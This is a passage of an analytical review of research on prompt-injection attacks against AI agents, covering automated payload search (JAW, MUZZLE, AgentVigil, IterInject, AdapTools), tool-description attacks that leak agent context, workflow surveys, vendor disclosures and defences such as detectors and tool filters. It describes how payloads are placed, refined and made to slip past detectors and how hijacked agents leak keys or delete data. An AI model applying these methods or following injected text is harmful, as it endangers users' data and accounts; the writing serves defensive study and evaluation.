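The version without the trigger reached the goal in one pair out of nine, which is the largest drop in the table but also the least informative result. This version had to work out what would start the agent, and in the other eight pairs it never produced a suspicious tool call. The agent probably didn't run in most of those trials, and if so, they tested neither the model nor the limits around it. An attacker on a public project can often find out what starts the agent by reading the workflow file. Still, the result shows that a condition on who or what starts the agent can stop an attack completely if an outsider can't satisfy it.

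Prompt provenance changed the outcome in only one pair. In the other eight, it saved 0.7 to 1.7 iterations on average. Its effect was uneven against the prompt-level and model-level defences, where one would expect it to help most. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the average iterations needed for a suspicious call from 6.0 to 1.3. With all three Qwen models, JAW took slightly longer with provenance than without, though a difference of a third of an iteration over three trials could easily be chance.

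The capability profile appears more important, because JAW lost four pairs without it. But three of those were in the weakly limited workflow, where knowledge of the limits should matter least. Without any such profile, evolutionary search succeeded in all three of these pairs and AutoDAN-Turbo in two. Fendley and colleagues don't explain why JAW without its profile did worse there than simpler methods. In the two workflows with stronger limits, JAW without the profile still reached the goal in five of six pairs.

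That last figure complicates the comparison with the older methods, which reached the goal in none of those six pairs. JAW got past the limits in five of them without a capability profile, so the profile can't explain most of its advantage. The verification step may explain it, because each failed plan gives JAW information about what the software blocks. JAW can then learn during the search much of what a profile would have provided at the start. Its stock of attack strategies and its instructions to the mutator may also have helped. The ablation kept all three, so it can't separate the value of knowing the target from the value of a better search.

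It is also unclear what each version knew. According to the caption of the results table, each version lacks one analysis, but the accompanying text describes a series in which each version adds one kind of knowledge to the previous one. On the second reading, the version without prompt provenance also lacked a capability profile and succeeded in eight pairs, while the next version, which had provenance, succeeded in five, so the extra knowledge would have made the attack worse. The caption's reading is more plausible, but a replication should settle the point before anyone relies on the separate contribution of each analysis.

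### Whether the older methods had a fair chance

Fendley and colleagues don't state whether they gave the older methods the trigger. Without it, the comparison would be of little use, because a payload can't hijack an agent that never starts. The results suggest that the older methods had it. Evolutionary search produced suspicious tool calls in six of the nine pairs, spread over all three workflows, while JAW without the trigger did so in only one. The older methods could have discovered the trigger conditions themselves, but it would be odd for them to do so more often than JAW's own mutator.

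The small number of iterations is a bigger concern. *AttriGuard* (2026) used the same evolutionary framework, OpenEvolve, to attack a different defence, and allowed up to 200 evaluations per case. It also kept two groups of candidates, which occasionally exchanged members, to preserve variety. Fendley and colleagues allowed ten iterations and, to save computing resources, followed a single line of payloads. They chose ten because improvements tailed off after that in preliminary runs of up to a hundred iterations, but they give no figures for those runs and don't say which method those runs used. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test of a defence shouldn't artificially limit how much computation the attacker can use. The experiment shows that this search didn't get past the stronger limits within ten iterations, but not what a longer search would achieve.

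The search received some guidance from rewards of 1 point for causing a tool call, 5 for a call involving sensitive data and 100 for getting the data out. These rewards distinguish a refusal from a partial success, but they don't show the mutator which planned call failed or whether software blocked it.

AutoDAN-Turbo was probably at a greater disadvantage. Liu and colleagues designed it for chat models and needed only the target's written reply. Their version first builds its library in a warm-up stage by attacking many different requests and comparing pairs of attempts to find what raised the score. Fendley and colleagues don't report a comparable stage, and ten iterations on a single goal would provide little material for a library. In the published results, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 7.6 iterations to obtain a suspicious call from Claude Haiku 4.5, with a spread of 5.7. If that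 spread is a standard deviation, trials of at most ten iterations can't produce it, so either the entry contains an error or these runs exceeded the stated limit.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. For example, three-year survival under one medical treatment is not comparable with two-year survival under another. The same problem arises here because JAW and the search count iterations differently. An iteration of JAW may be only a failed verification, or a verification followed by a full run, while an iteration of the search tries a payload on the workflow.

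JAW also does much of its work before the first iteration. Analysing the paths and recovering the prompt and tools together take about nine minutes per workflow on average, and the recovery costs $0.62 in model fees. Of the workflows that reach the refinement stage, 90% finish within an hour, though Fendley and colleagues give no average cost for that stage. These figures are low enough for a maintainer to repeat the test after a major change and for an attacker to try JAW on many projects.

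In the weakly limited workflow, that preparation brought no clear benefit. Evolutionary search needed fewer iterations than JAW against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.7 against 5.0) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0 against 2.7), and slightly more against Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.5 against 3.0). An attacker may not need JAW's analyses when an agent has few limits in code, so the effort they require may not protect such an agent.

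It is hard to say how far these results apply to other workflows. Gao broke a safety classifier in 21 of 30 cases, and even with that many cases the 95% confidence interval for the success rate ran from 54% to 86%. The JAW experiment has only nine pairs, and they are not independent, because the three pairs in each workflow share the same limits and surrounding text. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Fendley and colleagues attacked. The newer models may refuse more often, but an attacker can also use one as the mutator, so attacks could now succeed more or less often. A plan that has already passed verification stays valid when the model changes, because the workflow's software will still carry out the same calls if the new model makes them.

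## How many public workflows can be hijacked

The ablation covered only three workflows, but Fendley and colleagues also used JAW to look for hijackable ones among 112,568 workflows from GitHub and 9,154 templates from n8n. They reported that an outsider could hijack 4,174 of the workflows and eight of the templates. In the same month, May 2026, Wang and colleagues published results from running TaintAWI on 13,392 GitHub workflows. It flagged 519, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them as exploitable.

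Both GitHub results come to 3.7% (4,174 out of 112,568, and 496 out of 13,392). The two teams counted different workflows and different attacks, so the match is almost certainly a coincidence and not confirmation of either estimate.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Wang and colleagues started from a list of GitHub actions (reusable workflow steps) for AI tasks and searched for workflow files that use them, so most of their 13,392 workflows involve a language model.

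Fendley and colleagues started from 55,684 projects that had at least one workflow file and had changed within the past year. They required recent activity because agentic workflows are more likely to appear in maintained projects, which suggests that they hadn't filtered out workflows without agents. If so, their 3.7% is a share of all workflows, including the many that only run tests or publish releases. They don't report how many of the 112,568 workflows contain an agent.

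The projects that Wang and colleagues found had 78,477 workflow files, 17% of which used an AI action. As a rough estimate, if 17% of the workflows in the JAW survey were also agentic, there would be about 19,200 of them, and JAW's 4,174 would be 22% of those. The true share of agentic workflows is probably below 17%, because Wang and colleagues looked only at projects that already used AI, so JAW's rate is probably above 22%. As a share of all workflow files, TaintAWI's 496 is 0.6% of 78,477. On either basis, JAW's rate is about six times TaintAWI's.

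Neither rate can be generalised to all of GitHub. Fendley and colleagues don't explain how they chose their projects from the active ones on the site, and Wang and colleagues left out workflows that start an agent from their own scripts.

The n8n result, 0.09%, is even harder to interpret. Many templates may have no agent. Users also adapt templates and connect them to their own accounts, so one hijackable template could have thousands of live copies or none.

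### Prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script

TaintAWI looks for two patterns. In prompt-to-agent, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, as with the bug-report agent. In prompt-to-script, the outsider's text influences the model's answer, and a later step in the workflow acts on that answer, so the model doesn't need tools.

Google published an official example workflow with a prompt-to-script flaw. The model sorted several issues at once and returned each issue's number and the labels that issue should have. A script checked the labels before applying them, but not whether the numbers belonged to the issues under review, so one malicious issue could make the script relabel a different one. Wang and colleagues found more than 100 workflows that had adopted the example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported it.

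Of the 496 confirmed cases, 103 follow the prompt-to-agent pattern and 419 follow prompt-to-script, with 26 following both. JAW plans sequences of tool calls for an agent to make, so its 4,174 workflows are better compared with the 103 prompt-to-agent cases than with all 496. JAW's count is about 40 times larger than 103, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that the teams differ on whether to count attacks that need a trusted user to start the agent. TaintAWI treats a path as closed if only trusted users can start it. Fendley and colleagues also count attacks in which a maintainer unwittingly helps, such as by starting the agent on an issue that contains hidden text.

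Anthropic's Claude Code action shows how much the maintainer's role could matter. The action has a setting that limits who may start it, and it appears in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows but accounts for only 13 of the 496 confirmed cases. If we count attacks that depend on a maintainer's help, many of the other 5,199 workflows might also be hijackable. Fendley and colleagues don't report how many of their 4,174 depend on such help. JAW also finds agents that TaintAWI's search left out, and text that an agent fetches during the run, but I expect these to matter less than the maintainer's role.

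The distinction matters to maintainers because a stranger who can start the agent himself can attack hundreds of projects in one night. If he has to wait for somebody at each project to start it, the attack is slower and more likely to be noticed.

### What each team did to confirm a case

Wang and colleagues read all 519 flagged workflows and judged 23 to be false alarms. They didn't run the other 496. Reading a workflow can establish that an outsider's text reaches the model and that nothing in the workflow blocks it, but not whether the model would follow the attacker's instructions or whether the workflow still runs.

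Some of the workflows may well be dormant. Of the 496 cases, 343 were previously unknown, and 156 of those were in projects with no stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and no successful workflow runs. The researchers gave priority to the other 187 for disclosure.

"Exploitable" also covers very different degrees of harm, and the total counts a misplaced label the same as a stolen key. In 391 cases the affected operations include changes on GitHub, such as new labels or comments, and in 307 they include running commands or tools. Only four involve sending data out over the network.

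TaintAWI also missed some cases. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that four other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, 100 from each scanner, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. The four scanners raised thousands of alerts on the full collection, so TaintAWI could have missed more than a hundred cases, not counting any that all five scanners missed. The headline comparison, in which TaintAWI finds all 496 cases and the best rival finds 78, is less informative because the 496 are by definition cases that TaintAWI found.

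JAW's results should be stronger evidence, since it can run an attack on a private copy of a workflow and look for a planted secret. But Fendley and colleagues count 4,174 workflows as "hijackable" without stating how many they executed individually. They define a previously unknown vulnerability as one for which JAW produced an attack that worked from start to finish, but elsewhere they call a workflow hijackable if it meets three conditions: the outsider's text enters the prompt, secrets are available during the run, and the agent has the means to obtain and disclose them. A workflow can meet all three without anyone having attacked it.

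All 4,174 workflows could have been executed by running several machines in parallel. At JAW's average of 481 seconds per workflow, recovering the prompts and tools would take about 560 hours of machine time and about $2,600 in model fees. Most of the payload searches would take up to another hour each. Another option was to test one workflow and apply the result to others that use the same action, since the 4,174 involve only 15 widely used actions. That would be reasonable for near-identical copies but risky otherwise, because the same model was much harder to hijack in one of the ablation's workflows than in another.

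Testing a random sample would take little effort and would be enough to estimate how many of the 4,174 workflows can be hijacked. If attacks on 100 randomly chosen workflows all succeeded, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the total would resist.

The cases that Fendley and colleagues describe individually are more convincing than the total. They list 11, nine from GitHub and two from n8n. Six of the nine GitHub workflows had a warning in the prompt, and three of those six also had limits in code. The other three GitHub workflows had neither. Owners or vendors had paid a bounty for three of the 11 cases and acknowledged four more, and the other four had so far only been reported.

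### How defaults and templates spread a mistake

TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a sensitive point if anyone could start them. Restrictions on who may start the agent closed the path in 362 of these. In 335 of the 362, a setting in the action closed it, alone or together with a condition in the workflow. Maintainers had written an effective condition of their own in only 56.

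Since only 21 of the 1,033 actions have such a setting, most of the protection comes from a handful of popular ones. The share of confirmed cases varies enormously from one action to another:

| Action | Limits who may start it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code base action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
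| Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI inference action | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The shares come from dividing the published counts, and they overstate what the setting achieves because TaintAWI treats an effective setting as closing the path. Actions with one were therefore bound to do well. The actions also do different jobs. A workflow that summarises every new issue has to accept text from strangers, whereas one that writes code on request usually doesn't. Even so, the two-hundredfold difference between the first and last rows suggests that an action's developer has more influence over the number of open workflows than the maintainers who use it.

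Templates have a similar effect. GitHub offered an official starter workflow that asks a model to summarise each new issue and posts the summary as a comment. The template passed the model's answer to a shell unsafely, so text from the answer could run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but the fix didn't reach copies that people had already made. Of the 519 workflows that TaintAWI flagged, 93 (18%) still had the old version.

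The population of public workflows has also changed since these surveys. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) found 4,533 workflow files built with GitHub's own agentic framework, across 1,528 projects. They labelled the instructions in a sample of almost 300, and only 9.4% explicitly addressed prompt injection. This figure measures only how common written warnings are. The framework also restricts who may start an agent and stores keys separately, and these protections don't depend on the warnings.

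Of the 365 more popular projects that Khelifi and colleagues examined, 108 had at least one workflow whose source file belonged to another project. A mistake in one of these shared files could spread in the same way as the one in GitHub's template.

### The April disclosures and what the vendors changed

A month before the JAW paper, its co-author Aonan Guan published attacks on three coding agents under the same name, "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and reported the attacks to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which all confirmed them. In each attack, text from an outsider led the agent to reveal keys.

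| Agent | Where the defence failed | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Code level: the agent had broader tools than a review needs, with keys within their reach | Blocked one tool and updated the security documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Prompt level: the outsider's text overrode the safety instructions | Added further warnings to the system prompt | $1,337 |
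| GitHub Copilot Agent | All three levels, including a network firewall and a scan for secrets | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

These attacks don't independently confirm JAW's results, because the research groups overlap and two of the 11 cases in the JAW paper involve the same Anthropic and Google tools.

Much of the public record also comes from Guan, including the description of Anthropic's and Google's repairs. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's bounty as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek and ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post give it as $1,337.

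Google's change left the agent's tools as they were and added more text at the level that had just failed. Anthropic's change is better because software enforces it, but it removes one tool instead of allowing only those a security review needs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with a different payload. This is a plausible prediction, but he hadn't tried a full bypass. Fendley and colleagues found that lists of forbidden commands can leave equivalent ones available. Two weeks after Guan's post, Microsoft reported the file-reading flaw in a related product, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action.

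None of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier when The Next Web reported on the attacks. CVE identifiers are reference numbers in a public catalogue of security flaws, which many scanning tools use to warn people about vulnerable software. Workflows often name a fixed version of an action, so a maintainer who had chosen an old version would keep running it without warning. Anthropic had known about its flaw since October 2025 and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 in November, after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens.

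The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established process for flaws that arise from a model's behaviour. That is a reasonable explanation for Google's repair, since it's hard to call a version "fixed" when the only change is a stronger warning. It is less persuasive for Anthropic's repair, which restricted the agent's access to keys it didn't need. Such access is an ordinary access-control fault, and users can check whether their version includes the restriction.

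By the time they published, Wang and colleagues had obtained CVE identifiers for two of the flaws they had reported, one in nnU-Net, a medical imaging tool (CVE-2026-44246), and one in XTuner, a tool for training language models (CVE-2026-42848). Several more were pending. Both affected workflows use the Claude Code action, but the identifiers correctly apply to the projects, whose maintainers made the mistake of combining the action with strangers' text. An advisory for a shared action or template would help more people, because a project's users don't normally run its workflows.

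Of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues prioritised, 102 were in projects with no private way to report a security flaw, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses, and 24 cases were accepted or fixed. Google also updated its security guidance after the researchers pointed out that its action had no default limits on who could start it.

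Fendley and colleagues report seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations. These may protect more than seven of the 4,174 workflows, because a repair to a shared action can protect every project that receives the new version. They allowed 45 days for repairs before publishing and withheld the payloads for unresolved cases, but they don't estimate how many of the 4,174 workflows remained unresolved.

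### Running an attack or reading the files

TaintAWI analysed all 13,392 workflows in just over 12 minutes, about a twentieth of a second each. JAW's analyses take almost nine minutes per workflow before it starts refining a payload. The 12 minutes exclude the work of describing each action and reviewing the alerts by hand, so the comparison makes TaintAWI look faster than it is, but the difference is about ten thousand times. TaintAWI also only reads the files, so it creates no working payload that somebody could steal or misuse.

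Unlike reading a workflow, a successful attack shows that a particular model in that workflow followed an outsider's text and got past whatever limits were in place. It can also settle a dispute. According to The Next Web, GitHub first dismissed the Copilot attack as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later paid for the report.

However, the result is specific to that model and set-up, and an attack may fail only because the model refused. TaintAWI would still list such a workflow. Its total therefore overestimates how many projects an attacker could currently steal from, but it is more suitable as a list of workflows to repair, because nobody should have to rely on the model to refuse.

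The lack of live tests matters less for prompt-to-script cases, which make up most of TaintAWI's confirmed cases. The model only has to answer an ordinary question wrongly, which doesn't look dangerous, and the workflow file shows how the script responds to that answer. Live tests matter more for the 103 prompt-to-agent cases, where trained refusals or a sandbox might stop the attack.

Both methods can miss an attack that spreads from one workflow to another. Wang and colleagues cite the security company Snyk's analysis of one such attack, Clinejection. It began with a prompt injection in a GitHub issue, then exploited a separate weakness in how GitHub workflows share stored files to reach the process that publishes releases, so an outsider could publish a package. TaintAWI doesn't model the file-sharing weakness, and JAW's check for theft would detect the initial injection only if it leaked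 a planted secret.

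## MUZZLE and other attacks that learn by watching the agent

JAW and TaintAWI look for routes into an agent by analysing workflow files. A web agent, which operates a browser on its user's behalf, has no such file. It decides during the task which pages to open, and strangers may have written part of any page. MUZZLE, a testing system from Northeastern University and Mozilla, therefore runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what it reads and does. MUZZLE then uses the record to choose where to plant a payload and how to revise it.

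The attacker in *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) runs his own copy of the agent and records everything that passes between it and the model, so he sees the whole input context at every step, including the system prompt. *MUZZLE* calls him black-box because he has no special access to the agent's code or settings, but he knows more than that label suggests. For the final attack, he needs only an ordinary account on a website that the victim's agent visits, or a website of his own.

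### How MUZZLE chooses a place and a payload

Suppose a user asks her agent to find a bicycle on a classified-ads site and ask the seller whether it is still available. MUZZLE first lets the agent do this without interference. A language model then condenses the record of this run into a list of steps, each with an action, the part of the page involved and the page's address. Another model ranks the places where a payload could go by how likely the agent is to see text there, whether an ordinary user can write there, and how much text fits.

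MUZZLE then gives the agent the attacker's goal, such as deleting the user's account, as if the user had asked for it. The record of this run shows which pages and forms the goal involves. This partly replaces JAW's capability profile, but a failed run is harder to interpret than a failed JAW probe, because the website may have blocked the agent, or the model may have refused or got lost.

Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked location and reruns the user's task to find where a payload would appear in the input context. It saves the first model request that contains the placeholder, then replaces the placeholder with each candidate payload in turn and sends the result to the model. A candidate is promising if the model's next step departs from the user's task. Testing a single request takes much less work than running the whole task. MUZZLE's loop for rewriting candidates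 comes from PAIR, but it also gives the rewriting model the agent's context.

MUZZLE puts the chosen payload on the page and runs the whole task. A judging model classifies the run as a success, a partial success (the agent adopted the attacker's goal but didn't complete it) or a failure. If the payload reached the model and had no effect, MUZZLE rewrites it. If the payload never reached the model, or arrived cut off, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list. An attacker who learns only that the attack failed can't tell whether to rewrite the payload or move it.

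### What the 44 attacks are

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE in The Zoo, a set of simulated websites that researchers can reset to the same state before each run. The user's tasks took place on a code-hosting site, a forum and a classified-ads site. A business database served only as a target. The ten attack goals included deleting an account, posting a scam link and sending the user's password to the attacker.

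The two agents were BrowserUse, in which one model both plans and acts, and Agent-E, in which one model plans and another operates the browser. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-32B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Neither agent had a dedicated defence against prompt injection.

MUZZLE's headline result, "44 distinct end-to-end attacks", is the number of successful searches. MUZZLE made five searches for each of 20 combinations of agent, model, task and goal. Of these 100 searches, 44 succeeded, and a person checked each success. At least one search succeeded in 19 of the 20 combinations, so the success rate is 44% per search and 95% per combination. Neither figure is a rate per attempt, because one search could include several attempts.

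Syros and colleagues report results by attempt for BrowserUse with GPT-4o. Of 55 searches, 9 succeeded at the first attempt and 18 by the end, so a tester who stopped after one attempt would have found half as many attacks. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 searches, so it often started the harmful task but then got stuck or returned to the user's task. *Conartist* (2026), which adapts MUZZLE to agents that operate a computer, limits it to three attempts per case. That limit seems reasonable for similar targets, since 16 of the 18 successes in the original experiment came within three attempts.

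On the code-hosting site, Agent-E completed the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 searches and BrowserUse in 3 of 15, both with GPT-4o. Syros and colleagues attribute the difference to Agent-E's split between a planning model and a model that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step worked, so it can't detect that the browser model is now following the attacker's instructions. The samples are small, but the explanation is plausible, and it gives developers a reason to show the planner what the browser model did.

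In three of the successful searches, text on one site led the agent to log in to a different service and destroy data there. For example, a reply on the classified-ads site led an agent to delete a table from the business database, although the user had asked only about a listing. The agent had stored logins for both. The damage a hijacked web agent could do therefore depends on every account it can log in to, not just the ones the user's task needs.

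Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's payloads with fixed templates from WASP, an earlier test of web agents. MUZZLE's payloads succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (87%) and the templates in 6 of 30. The comparison covers only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 87% measures how reliably its payloads work, not how often a search finds one. That reliability matters to defenders because an attacker can search on their own copy of the agent for as long as they like and use only the payloads that work.

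It is less clear how much of this success comes from watching the agent. In a small ablation with one goal and five searches per version, MUZZLE succeeded twice when it both ranked the places to put the payload and rewrote it. Eight versions with a random or fixed place, or without rewriting, never succeeded. But the fixed place was a title field too short for any of the payloads, and a person would have picked a longer field. None of the versions used plain PAIR without the agent's context, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the context improved the wording.

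Existing detectors did poorly on MUZZLE's payloads. Syros and colleagues tested nine detectors on 817 records of web pages with a payload inserted and 109 clean ones. DataSentinel caught 32% of the payloads and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean records. Another detector caught 90% of the payloads but flagged 98% of the clean records, too many to be useful. MUZZLE hadn't optimised its payloads to evade any of these detectors, so an attacker who did might get even more of them through.

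### AgentVigil, IterInject and AdapTools

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also revise payloads automatically, but they rely on different observations.

| System | What the attacker needs | What he learns from a failure | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUZZLE | His own copy of the agent, with its model traffic | The full record of the run | 20 combinations, five searches each | 44 of 100 searches succeeded |
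| AgentVigil | Use of the agent on similar tasks | Only that it failed | 142 AgentDojo scenarios, o3-mini | 71% of scenarios, against 38% for handwritten prompts |
| IterInject | Control of one source the agent reads, and a view of its actions | One of three failure labels, with an explanation | 510 AgentDojo scenarios, four models | 17.5% to 47.8% of scenarios, against 11.6% to 32.9% for handwritten prompts |
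| AdapTools | Control of a server that the agent calls | The model's reasoning, while preparing the attack | Tasks from a collection of 3,691, six models | 26.1% against GPT-4.1, against 12.0% for the best earlier method |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ.

AgentVigil's attacker can tell whether an attack worked by checking its effect, for instance by looking in the inbox where stolen data should arrive. With so little feedback, the choice of what to rewrite next matters a great deal. AgentVigil starts from a collection of handwritten templates, called seeds, and arranges their rewritten versions in a tree. It picks the next one by a rule of this form:

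priority = average score + c√(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of trials, n is the number of trials for this seed and its descendants, and c is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have done well, and the second favours those that have had few trials. The score is the share of scenarios in which a seed succeeds, plus a bonus for succeeding where earlier seeds failed.

AgentVigil's search contributed less than the headline result suggests. On AgentDojo, its starting templates succeeded in 63% of scenarios, and the search raised this to 71%. On a benchmark of web tasks with GPT-4o, the benchmark's own prompts succeeded 36% of the time and AgentVigil's starting templates 54%, which the search raised to 70%. Better templates therefore explain most of the gain in the first test and about half in the second. Defenders can use a similar approach. *CoDeL* (2026), a defence that develops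 alongside the attacks on it, starts its tree search from 20 handwritten templates.

AgentVigil's best payloads also worked on new tasks, but not on every model. They succeeded in 65% of unseen AgentDojo scenarios with o3-mini, the model used in the search, but in only 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 8% for handwritten prompts. Refining payloads against one model can apparently make them less effective than generic ones against another.

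IterInject gives the rewriting model more information. After each attempt, the model receives a label, an explanation and the history of earlier attempts. Fixed rules assign the label, which is success (3 points), partial (2), detected (1) or ignored (0). "Detected" means that the agent recognised the payload and refused, which presumably scores higher than "ignored" because the payload had some effect.

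The history of attempts helped most with thefts that required several steps. In an ablation on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, IterInject tried to make an agent running Qwen3.5-27B both obtain information and send it out. Good starting templates and repeated revision achieved this in 34% of cases, and adding the history raised the rate to 60%. For attacks that required a single harmful action, the history made little difference (67% without it and 69% with it). Chen and colleagues didn't test a version that replaced the four labels with plain success or failure, so it is unclear how much the labels contribute.

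In tests on the same scenarios, IterInject beat AgentVigil on three of the four models in AgentDojo. Its largest lead was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (47.8% against 39.2%), and it was slightly behind on GLM-5.1 (17.5% against 18.2%). On InjecAgent, it was clearly ahead on two models, level on one and slightly behind on the fourth. Richer feedback may help, but the two systems also use different templates and rewriting methods.

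Chen and colleagues then attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reached five of nine goals, compared with one of nine for the unrevised instructions. Claude Code was running on MiniMax-M2.1, with every permission request approved automatically, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with one of Anthropic's own models and a user who checks its requests.

The researchers also examined why revision works. Attention is how a model weighs the parts of its input. In Qwen3.5-27B, successful payloads received more attention in layers 31 to 47 than failed ones did, and revising a payload tended to increase that attention. When they blocked attention to the payload in those layers, 9 of 28 successful attacks changed outcome, compared with 4 when they blocked it in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. IterInject had no access to the model's attention and found payloads that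 attracted more of it just by observing what the agent did.

AdapTools addresses a different problem, which is that a model may refuse a harmful action because it has nothing to do with the user's task. Its better-informed attacker controls a server that supplies the agent with data, so he sees the agent's latest tool call. From records of ordinary tasks, AdapTools estimates which tool usually comes next:

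M(i, j) = (times that tool j followed tool i) / (times that any tool followed tool i)

If a payment followed 30 of 100 searches for a café, M would be 0.3. AdapTools finds the most likely next tool, then picks the harmful tool whose description is most similar to it. Choosing tools this way instead of at random raised the success rate from 21.4% to 26.1% against GPT-4.1, and from 52.7% to 60.6% against Qwen3-8B.

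This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a single fact about the target helps an attacker, and the gain is modest. It may be smaller for an attacker who wants something specific. AdapTools counts a success when the agent calls the chosen tool, so an attacker who wants money but targets an agent that is tidying files would only get it to delete some of them. Making an agent do *something* harmful is easier than making it do one particular thing, so testers should report results for a fixed goal separately.

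### How much an outsider can learn

An attacker can learn the most about an agent when its code is open source. BrowserUse and Agent-E are open source, so anyone can install them, read their system prompts and record their requests. Fendley and colleagues had the same kind of instrumented access to public GitHub workflows. However, an installed copy doesn't contain the victim's current task, her stored logins, or any instructions her employer added.

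Observing the agent's behaviour is the next best option, but it can involve very different levels of access. Syros and colleagues argue that their method also works on proprietary agents, because an attacker can intercept the requests between the agent and the model. This is plausible if the agent sends those requests from the user's computer, but much less so if it runs entirely on the provider's machines, where the traffic never passes through the attacker's network. The attacker could still open an account and watch what the agent does, which is closer to the access that AgentVigil or IterInject assumes.

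An attacker may also get the agent to reveal its context. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious tool and waits for people to install it. The tool's name and description lead the agent to choose the tool and include private context in its input. Code in the tool can then send that input to the attacker.

To write these descriptions, Jia and colleagues trained a small model on 800 simulated users. Its reward was 0 when the agent ignored the tool and 1 + R when the agent chose it. R, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the tool's input matched the private context. They then tested the resulting tools on 200 other simulated users.

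| What the attacker wanted | How often the agent chose the tool | What leaked when it did |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | Almost the exact text (similarity 0.99 out of 1) |
| The conversation so far | 89% | Most of the text (similarity 0.85) |
| The list of installed tools | 86% | On average, 65% of the tool names |

These results are for an agent running Qwen3-8B, the model that Jia and colleagues used in training. With six other models, the agent chose the tool in 56% to 85% of cases. In the most realistic test, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 could choose from 19 harmless tools and the malicious one. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and in those cases the input it gave the tool had a similarity of 0.77 to the private context. Four detectors missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions.

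ContextLeak shows that large parts of an agent's context can leak, but the attack isn't an easy way to prepare a prompt injection. The victim has to install the tool first, and the attacker may then need nothing else, because the tool's code may be able to read the victim's files directly. A list of tool names also gives an attacker much less information than a capability profile. Jia and colleagues didn't try to extract the system prompt, so their results don't show how well companies keep it secret.

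### Whether hiding the prompt helps

The argument for keeping an agent's prompt private is that it makes attacks take more work. The attacker has to guess which warnings surround the injected text and which tools the agent has. Wrong guesses waste attempts, and the company may notice a string of strange failures.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security should depend only on keeping its key secret, which is a reason not to rely on a secret prompt. A company can replace a leaked key with an equally good one. It can also reword a leaked prompt, but the new prompt will usually describe the same tools and rules, so the attacker keeps most of what they learned. If a vendor uses the same prompt for all its customers, one leak exposes them all, and any warning that works only because nobody has read it will stop working for every customer.

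The experiments suggest that hiding the prompt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. In the JAW ablation, the attacker usually needed only one or two more iterations without the recovered prompt. IterInject's attacker sees neither the system prompt nor the user's request, but still hijacked up to 47.8% of AgentDojo scenarios. However, these agents weren't relying on hidden warnings for protection. A stronger test would repeatedly attack one agent that has a carefully written private prompt, give half of the attackers a copy of that prompt, and compare how many attempts each group needs.

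Practising on the target agent seems to help an attacker more than having the text of its prompt. MUZZLE's successes against GPT-4o doubled when it could revise its attack after a failed run, while AgentVigil's payloads did badly on a model it hadn't refined them against. A provider that runs the agent on its own machines could therefore slow attackers by limiting repeated attempts and investigating accounts that make them. These measures don't work for an open-source agent, because attackers can practise on their own computers.

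A defence can also use secrecy as Kerckhoffs intended, by relying on a secret that is easy to replace. DataSentinel, the detector that caught 32% of MUZZLE's payloads, asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of tampering. A defender could change the key for every request, so an old key would be useless to an attacker. DataSentinel still missed all of ContextLeak's malicious descriptions. Changing the key doesn't help if the model still repeats it correctly during an attack.

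Limits on tools don't need to be secret to work. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Chen and colleagues tried AgentDojo's tool filter, which restricts which tools the agent may use. Handwritten prompts, AgentVigil and IterInject had success rates between 32.9% and 47.8% without the filter, and each fell to 0.4%, or about 2 of 510 scenarios, with it. Chen and colleagues didn't search for attacks that use only the permitted tools, and Wang, Siu and colleagues note that such attacks remain possible and that the restriction makes the agent less useful. Still, an attacker who reads the filter's rules learns only which tools he can't use, whereas reading a secret warning would show him what his prompt has to get around.

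## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against its own targets

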